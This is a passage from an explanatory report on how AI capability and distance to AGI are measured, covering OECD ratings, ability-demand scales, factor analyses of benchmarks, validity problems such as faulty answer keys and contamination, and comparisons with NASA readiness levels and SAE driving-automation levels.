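| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and AI agents |
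| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Systems that cope with modest changes in lighting and shape |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

The nine ratings describe AI as a whole rather than any one system. AI's 3 for language was based on GPT-4o, but its 3 for creativity was based on AlphaZero, and the experts considered language models typical level 2 systems in creativity. Even a single rating can mix different strengths. In social interaction, GPT-4o reached level 2 because it remembered earlier exchanges well, while AIBO reached it because it had a body and basic perception. Measuring how far GPT-4o was from AGI would require a separate set of ratings for it.

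A 3 on one scale also doesn't mean the same as a 3 on another. The OECD points out that AI would overcome hallucinations at level 5 on the knowledge scale, while the critical evaluation of knowledge is at level 3 on the metacognition scale. Some scales use average human performance as their reference and others use expert performance. Every rating is a 2 or a 3 partly because the experts who designed the scales put the steps AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones at the top.

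The OECD's report is unclear about how much of a level's description a system must meet, an ambiguity it shares with the phrase "most cognitive tasks" in "Levels of AGI". One chapter requires most aspects of the ability described, and another refers to all of them. The experts seem to have used the looser rule for language, since they rated AI at level 3 despite its hallucinations and weak analytical reasoning.

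The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Two of the scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical abilities, so a system that matched people at every mental task but had no robot body would fall short. It could still qualify as AGI under DeepMind's levels.

The ratings are now old. The OECD rated problem solving at only level 2 partly because language models, including a preview of OpenAI's o1, were brittle. Those models are several generations behind GPT-6 Astra. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 but does not appear to have published new ratings.

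### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

A user choosing a system for a job cannot tell directly from a percentile or a level whether the system can do the work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks and systems on the same scales, so a user can compare what a task demands with what a system can do.

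Their method uses 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. Guidelines describe the levels of demand on each scale, from 0 (none) to 5 or above, and give three example questions for each level.

A language model applies the guidelines to each question. For example, in one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look may demand level 4 in social cognition but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales and checked the language model's ratings against human ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of the same scales, with GPT-4o as the rater.

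The scale for the amount of work separates how long a task is from how much skill it requires, which ordinary scores mix up. Suppose an exercise contains ten easy additions and counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each addition right 97% of the time would pass only about 74% of such exercises, even though each addition is no harder than it would be alone. A low score would therefore be a poor measure of the model's grasp of arithmetic.

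To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues plot a characteristic curve, which shows how a system's success rate changes as the demand on one scale rises. In item response theory, the usual measure of ability is the level of demand at which the success rate is 50%. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly at reasoning level 2, 60% at level 3 and 40% at level 4, its reasoning ability by this measure is about 3.5. The choice of questions for each curve matters because many also require specialist knowledge, and failures due to missing knowledge would make the model's reasoning look worse than it is.

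Once the questions are rated, one system's ability scores do not depend on which other systems took the test. This is an advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index, where new results from one model can move the scores of others. The scales also have no upper limit, so Zhou and colleagues expect that progress in AI will not saturate them. But if a system answers nearly all the hardest questions correctly, its curve never falls to 50%, and the evaluators need harder questions to find its level.

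The ability profiles helped explain differences between the 15 language models in the study. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models that reasoned step by step at length were better at quantitative and logical reasoning and, to the researchers' surprise, at social cognition. A composite score might have shown the same increase for both kinds of improvement.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of how a profile can predict failure. A system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Comparing averages would predict success, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25. This weakness would not matter on a task that did not require the second ability.

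The researchers made their predictions with a statistical model trained on the demand ratings and each system's past results. It predicted success on individual questions better than methods that used numerical representations of the text or a fine-tuned language model, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not in the training data. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something more general than the quirks of particular tests. But the new tasks were still benchmark questions, and predicting success in interactive, practical work may be much harder.

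Other researchers are also trying to predict results question by question. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants predict whether an AI system answered particular benchmark questions correctly, and the organisers compare these predictions with unreleased results. Entries close on 30 November 2026, and the analysis is due in December.

### The weakest ability as the distance

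A profile gives no single distance to AGI, so it could not rank the invented systems A and B. One reply is to measure the distance from the weakest ability, because AGI requires breadth. Suppose the threshold is the median on every faculty. A system at the 90th percentile on nine of DeepMind's ten faculties and at the 20th on the other is then 30 percentile points short, while a system at the 45th on all ten is only five short. Burnell and colleagues do not propose this calculation, but they write that lagging behind people on even one faculty would clearly show that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in February 2026. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes him calling AI systems "very good at certain things, but very poor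 at certain things", and reports his view that developers must fix this before they reach AGI.

A system's weakest ability is a reasonable test of whether it has reached the threshold, but it is a poor measure of how much work remains, as are the steps between DeepMind's levels. In the AGI Score, GPT-4 had zero for both auditory processing and long-term memory storage. Of these two, GPT-5 improved only on auditory processing, so its lowest score was still zero.

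The lowest rating is also especially sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is at the median on all ten faculties, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of five percentile points. The lowest of the ten estimates would be at about the 42nd percentile on average, so the system would appear to have a weakness it does not have. Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to state the uncertainty of each rating, and stating it matters most for the lowest rating.

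It is also uncertain how much a weak faculty would limit a system in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system would struggle with long projects if it could not plan, and with complex dealings with people if it had poor social cognition, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. The effect probably depends on the job, as it does in Zhou and colleagues' example.

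A profile can be reduced to a single distance from a particular job's requirements. The OECD (2026) calculates this distance, the AI Capability Gap, by comparing its nine indicators with the abilities each occupation requires. By this measure, current AI is closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from occupations that require contextual judgement and an understanding of other people. AGI has no agreed list of required abilities. For example, a system could pass the median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still be several levels short on the OECD's scale for handling objects.

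## How well the scales have been validated

A single score describes AI systems well only if systems that are better at one task tend to be better at the rest. The AGI Score and DeepMind's ten faculties are also valid only if tests and categories devised for people work for machines. Levels and expert ratings are useful only if different raters would agree on them. Any scale built on benchmarks needs correct answer keys that models have not already seen. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions much more thoroughly than others.

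### One dimension or several

Test-takers who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains these correlations with a small number of hidden variables, called factors. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If a single factor explained 100% of the variance, a model's position on that factor would determine its score on every test.

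In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, so one ability may improve while another declines. The sample was small for this kind of analysis and the statistical model fitted the data poorly, though a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks similarly.

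Most later studies found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

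Three studies had similar findings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both used results from Artificial Analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five tests in his main analysis.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
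|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% (the other two: 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (counting each reasoning setting separately) | 12 | 79% |

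The percentages are only roughly comparable because Burnell and colleagues used a procedure that spreads the variance over several factors, which makes the largest one look smaller. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding when to stop adding them. Zhu notes that another team, using a more lenient rule, found eight factors in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people and AI researchers still lack.

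Even so, one factor explains more of the variance in test scores in most of these samples of models than it does in people, where it typically explains 40% to 50%. This supports using one number to rank models on the kinds of test that the studies included.

After removing the main component, Epoch AI found a second one, on the borderline of statistical significance, that separated models good at working as agents from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Developers' priorities change, and the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026 suggests that Claude's weakness in mathematics may not have lasted.

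Epoch AI considers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

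In a deep world, a rise in the index should carry over to abilities that nobody has tested, whereas in a contingent world it would show progress only on the abilities that developers had worked on. An unusual task that no developer had trained for could test which is true, but outsiders can't be sure a task meets that condition because they don't know what the training data contain.

### Scale, effort and balance

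A strong common factor can arise simply because a sample mixes small, old models with large, new ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was almost as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI cautions that correlations are higher for benchmarks spanning many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

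Model size has a similar effect. A larger model trained on more text may get better at both law and chemistry because the text covers both, without relying on a single reasoning ability. Within families of similar models, Ruan and colleagues found that the main component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 reasoning tasks and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. Size explained only part of the correlation between tasks, however. When he removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level found in people.

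Developers now rarely publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. After this adjustment, the main factor accounted for 59.6% of the variance that the tests have in common, down from 74.5%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from -5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no fall. Adjusting for release date can also remove real differences in ability, because newer models are often more capable.

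Krakauer compared models only with others from the same period. On four tests, the main component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. He suggests that general ability was separating into more specialized abilities. But the second figure comes from only four models, and Zhu still found one dominant factor in a much larger sample from July 2026.

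None of these studies shows that any one model is balanced. Suppose three models take three tests:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 30 | 1 |
| Q | 50 | 60 | 2 |
| R | 80 | 90 | 3 |

The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variance, yet every model scores very poorly on memory. Factor analysis normally rescales each test to the same average and spread, which removes the difference between 90 and 3. If all three models scored zero on memory, the test would drop out of the analysis because its scores wouldn't vary. The zeros that GPT-4 and GPT-5 received for long-term memory storage would be lost for the same reason.

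The evidence for a common factor therefore supports the Epoch Capabilities Index and, to some extent, the Artificial Analysis index as rankings. The AGI Score has no comparable evidence, because only two models have published scores in its ten domains. That is too few to test for a common factor, since any two points lie on a straight line. No system has a full profile across DeepMind's faculties, and the OECD rated AI as a whole, so its nine ratings contain no differences between systems to analyse.

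### Human tests in machines

Suppose two children are equally good at arithmetic, but one is still learning English. That child will probably score lower on a test of word problems in English, because for that child the test also measures English. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores between groups may not reflect a difference in ability.

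A test can also measure different abilities in people and machines. Repeating a list of digits backwards tests working memory in people because they have to hold the digits in mind. A language model can access the whole list in its input while it writes the answer. Correctly reversing 30 digits would show remarkable memory in a person, but may show only that a model can copy text in reverse.

Invariance can fail even among language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how hard questions are for models in English and in translation. On average, 48% of the tested questions in a set of school mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, as did 32% of those in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Over both sets, the average shift would change a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to roughly 28% or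 72%.

Much of the direct evidence on people and machines comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three models answered a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, even pairs with opposite meanings, and their answers did not form the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. The answers were still consistent enough to pass a common reliability check, so that check can establish little on its own. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

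Ability tests are less exposed to this problem, because a model can't earn marks in algebra by agreeing with everything. But it can get the right answer in an unintended way. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes results in which leading reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy but often relied on shortcut rules.

One could reply, in keeping with DeepMind's focus on what a system can do, that a correct answer is still correct if the system took a shortcut. This argument works well if the test consists of the tasks that users care about, but less well if a few tasks stand in for a broad ability. A teenager who gets top marks in a physics exam can probably explain a related experiment, because those abilities usually go together in people. If a machine can have one without the other, the same marks support a much weaker conclusion. Burnell and colleagues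 accordingly list construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, as a source of uncertainty in their 2026 framework.

### The dispute over CHC theory

Another difficulty for the AGI Score is that psychologists disagree about the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory even for people. CHC combines two earlier theories, one with general intelligence at the top and one without it. In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom questioned whether the evidence supports so many separate broad abilities, and whether scores for those abilities add much once general intelligence is taken into account. If the scores don't add much, ten separate domains with equal weights are hard to justify as a description of the human mind.

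Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They point out that almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have moved towards CHC in revisions since the late 1990s. This shows that test makers found the theory useful, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is true, since a test designed around CHC categories is likely to produce scores that fit them.

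Only one study, by Ilić and Gignac, has directly tested the CHC structure in machines. They sorted their 12 tests into four CHC abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. They then fitted a model with a general factor above the four, but abandoned it because it produced two negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor covering both knowledge and reading worked better. But some of the reasoning and mathematics questions came from the same elementary mathematics exam, so the tests were poorly suited to separating those abilities. The result does not support the CHC structure in machines, but it is too weak to rule it out.

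The best defence of the AGI Score is that it does not depend on machines having the structure of abilities that Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory describes in people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* accepts that the theory can help designers avoid a battery of only one familiar kind of task. A system with full marks in every domain would be impressive however its abilities were related. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the theory's long record of research on people does not validate the tests and weights chosen for AI.

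Ordinary benchmarks often lack evidence of construct validity too. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them in *Measuring what matters* (2025). According to Zhu's summary, 53.4% had some evidence that they measured what they claimed to, and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Combining many benchmarks into an index can average out some of their individual flaws, but not a flaw they all share, such as having no tasks that take weeks.

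### Agreement between raters

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether independent raters would give a system the same AGI Score, DeepMind level or OECD ratings. This is a serious omission because all three depend on judgement. For the AGI Score, the likely size of the error depends on whether graders disagree at random or in a consistent direction. Suppose 20 of the 100 points are borderline, and each is a separate decision. If two graders decide them at random, most of their disagreements will cancel out, and their totals will usually differ by only a few points. If one grader is consistently generous and the other consistently strict, their totals will differ by 20 points, two-thirds of the reported gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

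Published ratings that use capability levels are easy to misread. Morris and colleagues called the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging AGI", but Krakauer summarises their paper as arguing that current systems were "Competent" narrow AI and had not reached any level of genuine AGI. This suggests that people applying the levels to a new model would need more detailed instructions, though it doesn't measure disagreement between raters, because Krakauer was describing the paper rather than rating a system.

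The OECD's use of a large group of experts should have corrected some individual errors, but a group's agreed rating doesn't show how much its members would have differed if they had rated separately. Simple percentage agreement would also be a misleading measure. The OECD rated five scales at 2 and four at 3, and two raters who assigned 2s and 3s at random in those proportions would agree on about 51% of the scales. If two real raters agreed on seven of the nine (78%), Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.55, because they would have achieved just over half of the possible improvement on guessing.

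Methods that rate tasks instead of whole systems have somewhat more evidence to support them, including Zhou and colleagues' comparison with human ratings. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses two raters for each of 19,576 test items, which at least shows where raters disagree. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, only one expert, the first author, labelled the abilities that each task required, and the team used those labels to help name their factors.

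Fitted indices need fewer human judgements, but some of their benchmarks use graders, and changing the graders can change a score, as happened at Artificial Analysis. Even agreement between graders would not be enough to validate a scale. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites research in which tests ranked systems in the wrong order, even though the results were moderately stable when researchers varied the questions and prompts.

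### Faulty questions and leaked answers

In 2026, two of the best-known benchmarks turned out to have serious faults. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. Scores from before the correction are therefore not directly comparable with later ones.

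The other was SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software and automated tests check the results. In February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be faulty, but those 82 problems alone make up about 16% of the full set.

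The audit also found contamination, meaning that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A capable model that writes its own correct solution may fail a faulty test, while one that has memorised the official solution passes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming.

Both benchmarks were among the inputs to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, and a statistical fit cannot detect errors in an answer key. On the invented hard test from the explanation of that index, model Y scored 20%, which put the test's difficulty at 136. Suppose a fifth of the questions have wrong answers in the key, so that nobody gets them right. A very strong model that solves 98% of the sound questions then scores only 78%, which puts its capability at 149. With the faulty questions removed, Y's score rises to 25%, the test's difficulty falls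 to 133, and the strong model's capability rises to 172. The correction adds only about two points to the capability of model Z, which scored 50%, so the errors distort the scale most at the top, where people look for signs of AGI.

The effect of faulty questions is easier to trace in a weighted average. If a test counts for 10% of the index and a fifth of its questions are faulty, a perfect system loses two points. With a cut-off, the same fault can make points impossible to earn. The AGI Score gives its two points for visual reasoning only to systems that score more than 80% on each of five tests. If 20% of the answer key for any one of those tests were wrong, a perfect system would score only 80% on it and get neither point.

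Errors and contamination may do less harm to rankings of models than to estimates of how fast models are improving. Zhu describes an index of benchmark scores modelled on a price index. When he removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the index's annual rate of change moved by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6.

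### A test against paid work

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance outside the test. In people, general intelligence predicts job performance and educational attainment fairly well. For AI, the evidence so far mostly concerns predictions from one benchmark to another. Ruan and colleagues fitted a formula only to models much weaker than GPT-4, then used GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict accurately how well it would do as an agent. Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles also predicted success on unfamiliar benchmark questions.

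Zhu used benchmarks closer to paid work. He took four that imitate professional or agentic tasks, including GDPval, and predicted models' scores on each from the other 11 benchmarks in his data. Release date and information about model scale explained 46% of the differences between models. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and a set of three factors explained 81%. So a single score explained most of the differences, and a profile of three factors added a little, though this advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The predictors also included the other three work-related benchmarks, which probably made prediction easier.

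None of this shows that a score predicts success in a job. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and an agreed way of marking the result, while a client may leave out important information and change the request halfway through. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can't replace tests of a system in the setting where people will use it.

In a proper test, researchers would first record each system's AGI Score, index value, level and ability profile. They would then give the systems several hundred paid jobs that clients had posted after the scores were recorded, so that no solution could have been in the training data. The systems would need the same tools and harness as when they earned their scores. Clients would decide whether to accept the work without knowing whether a person or a machine had done it, and the researchers would see which scale best predicted the acceptance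 rates. Each scale would have to predict them better than release date alone, ideally among models released within a few months of one another.

Such a test could also help decide between the AGI Score and Fourati's measure. It could compare two systems with the same arithmetic mean, one balanced and the other with a severe weakness. If clients accepted their work equally often, even on projects lasting weeks, there would be little reason to penalise imbalance. If the uneven system kept failing the long projects, the difference in acceptance rates would show how large the penalty should be.

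## What rating schemes for other technologies show

AGI scales are too new for anyone to have checked them against years of results outside the test. But engineers and regulators have rated spacecraft parts, cars and fridges for decades, and their schemes have run into some of the same problems, including unequal steps between levels and products that improve past the top of the scale.

### The evidence behind a readiness level

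NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s to assess how mature a technology is and compare different kinds of technology. The scale originally had seven levels, and a 1995 white paper extended it to nine, according to the National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*. A mission planner can use the levels to decide whether a new sensor is ready for a spacecraft or needs more work.

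A technology moves up a level only when its developers can produce a specified kind of evidence. This is a shortened version of the table in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*:

| Level | What the developers have achieved | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Peer-reviewed publication of the research |
| 2 | Formulated an application | Description of the concept, its feasibility and its benefits |
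| 3 | Shown that the critical function works in principle | Analysis or experiments that confirm key predictions |
| 4 | Tested a component in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Tested a component in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the scaling requirements |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
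| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Completed and qualified the actual system | Test results that verify the predictions |
| 9 | Flown the system on a successful mission | Documented results of the mission |

For a spacecraft part, the relevant environment might be a vacuum chamber that imitates space, while the operational environment is space itself.

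A readiness level always refers to a particular use. Under NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*, a camera that has worked in Earth orbit drops from level 9 to level 5, at least at first, if engineers put it in a different kind of spacecraft bound for Jupiter. The handbook also rates a whole system by its least mature part, so one component at level 2 keeps the spacecraft at level 2.

Many other organisations now use the nine levels. Some have tailored the definitions to their own products, according to *Technology Readiness Levels* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. A 6 at one agency may therefore not mean quite the same as a 6 at another.

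A readiness level refers to a particular use, and general AI doesn't have one. Millions of people use chatbots, so GPT-6 Astra is at level 9 as a chatbot. But "anything a person can do with their mind" is not an operational environment in which anyone could test it. AGI scales could still borrow the distinction between laboratory and operational environments. Most of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are closer to NASA's laboratory tests than to a mission.

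### Readiness and delay

In its 2006 assessment of major US weapon programmes, GAO found that development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in programmes that began with immature technologies, compared with 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2008) found that, among 28 NASA programmes, those that started with less mature technology also tended to fall further behind schedule.

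These comparisons do not prove that immature technology caused the overruns, because ambitious programmes tend to need new technology but may also have more complicated designs and more optimistic budgets. Overruns also don't measure how long a project takes. If managers allow 15 years for a new engine and it takes 15 years, there is no delay.

A technology's readiness level by itself gives only a rough forecast of the time remaining. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, used NASA data on how long aeronautical technologies took to move from one level to the next, and the times varied widely. Forecasters of AGI have even less evidence, because there is no set of completed AGI projects from which to estimate how long a system at a given level usually takes to reach AGI.

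### Why averaging levels goes wrong

Readiness levels are ordinal, and the steps between them may be very unequal. For this reason, Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, warned against calculating with the raw numbers. But because the levels have numbers, people are tempted to do arithmetic with them. In 2006, for example, Brian Sauser and colleagues proposed a "system readiness level", which multiplies the readiness levels of components by ratings of how well those components work together.

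Suppose project C has one part at level 3 and another at level 9, while project D has parts at levels 5 and 6. C's average is 6 and D's is 5.5, so C looks more mature. Now suppose the step from level 4 to level 5, where a technology leaves the laboratory, takes three times as much work as any other step. Numbers that reflected this would run 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11. C's parts would then be at 3 and 11, averaging 7, and D's at 7 and 8, averaging 7.5. D is now ahead, although neither project has changed. NASA's rule of taking the lowest level avoids this problem, since it puts D ahead on both sets of numbers.

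Conrow used pairwise comparisons to estimate more realistic values for the nine levels. These values make averages more defensible, but they still come from people's judgement of how large each step is.

The same warning applies to AGI scales with levels. For example, the OECD's nine ratings of AI average 2.4 out of 5, but this does not mean that AI was about halfway to human ability in late 2024.

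### Readiness plotted against generality

In *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2021) partly address the lack of a specified use by dividing each AI technology into layers of increasing generality and giving each layer its own readiness level. For example, a virtual assistant that obeys a fixed list of commands could be at level 9, while one that can discuss any subject and handle any request is still at level 3. On the resulting charts, readiness generally falls as generality rises.

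These charts separate two kinds of progress that a composite score would merge. Developers can make a narrow product more dependable, which raises readiness within a layer, or get a broader version to work at all. The charts can also show that a technology is in everyday use but still far from general.

But somebody has to define the layers for each technology, and the most general layer is the hardest to define. Its readiness level is therefore the least certain, although it matters most for AGI. The 2021 ratings also predate ChatGPT, so they don't describe today's assistants.

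For self-driving cars, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took their layers from the driving-automation levels of SAE International, an engineering association. As SAE describes them, these levels are a questionable measure of generality.

### Six ways to divide the driving

SAE first published its levels in 2014, in a document with the number J3016. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" cites them as its model. They were meant to give engineers, lawmakers and the public a common vocabulary, above all for what the person in the car still has to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts automated features by who does each part of the driving:

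| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Taking over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

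A Level 3 feature might drive in slow motorway traffic. The person behind the wheel can stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals them to. A Level 4 feature has to bring the car to safety by itself if nobody responds. Both work only within an operational design domain, a set of conditions that can include road types, speeds, weather and places. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

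The manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE driving automation level according to how it designed the feature, because SAE considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would conclusively establish the level. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a safety driver on board, and a Level 5 system does not automatically drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it can't handle. One car may have features at several levels, such as Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 valet parking.

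The 2021 edition describes the levels as nominal, meaning the numbers are only names for categories. A higher level does not imply a better or more sophisticated system, or one that manufacturers will introduce later. The edition does not allow fractional levels such as 2.5.

According to SAE, its driving automation scale combines two separate things, the system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs much more advanced technology. An accurate description of a feature therefore has to give both its level and its operating conditions.

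The levels have an obvious order, so calling them purely nominal seems to go too far. At each step, the system takes over more of the work or faces fewer restrictions. Under the same operating conditions, a Level 4 feature does more than a Level 3 feature. But when the conditions differ, the order doesn't show which feature was harder to build.

### How the categories became a roadmap

The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, which made J3016 the de facto global standard, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration listed the levels on its website under the heading "The Road to Full Automation" and told readers that self-driving vehicles would arrive by progressing through them. Suppliers advertise "Level 2+" systems, although the standard does not allow intermediate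 levels.

Companies did not reach the SAE levels of driving automation in numerical order, so a forecast that assumed they would master Level 3 before attempting Level 4 would have been wrong. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's dossier *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* dates the first Level 4 taxi service, Waymo's, to 2020 and the first sale of a Level 3 car, by Honda, to 2021. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

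*It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Stayton and Stilgoe, 2020) criticises the levels of driving automation for presenting progress as a gradual transfer of driving from people to machines. It argues that this draws attention away from the roads, rules and other people on which a self-driving car depends. Waymo's taxis, for example, reached Level 4 by operating only in selected areas.

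Defenders of J3016 can fairly point out that it warns against reading its levels as a ranking. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee responsible for J3016 compared it to a constitution, which should stay general while other groups work out the details. The engineer Philip Koopman wrote a user guide to J3016 that corrects common misreadings, such as the idea that a higher level means a safer car.

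But a warning deep in a technical document does little good if the labels suggest the opposite. Until September 2026, Levels 2 to 5 were named partial, conditional, high and full driving automation, which sound like stages of progress. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2026) then introduced plainer descriptions. Level 4 is now "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The new labels include the conditions and the person's role. The document's scope section also states that J3016 is not a safety standard.

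Regulators who want to know whether a system drives well therefore need a separate test. China includes one in its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, whose final text became public in September, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that from July 2027, these systems must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. A car's level determines whether the standard applies to it, but passing depends on an assessment of the manufacturer, a review of its safety case and confirmatory tests.

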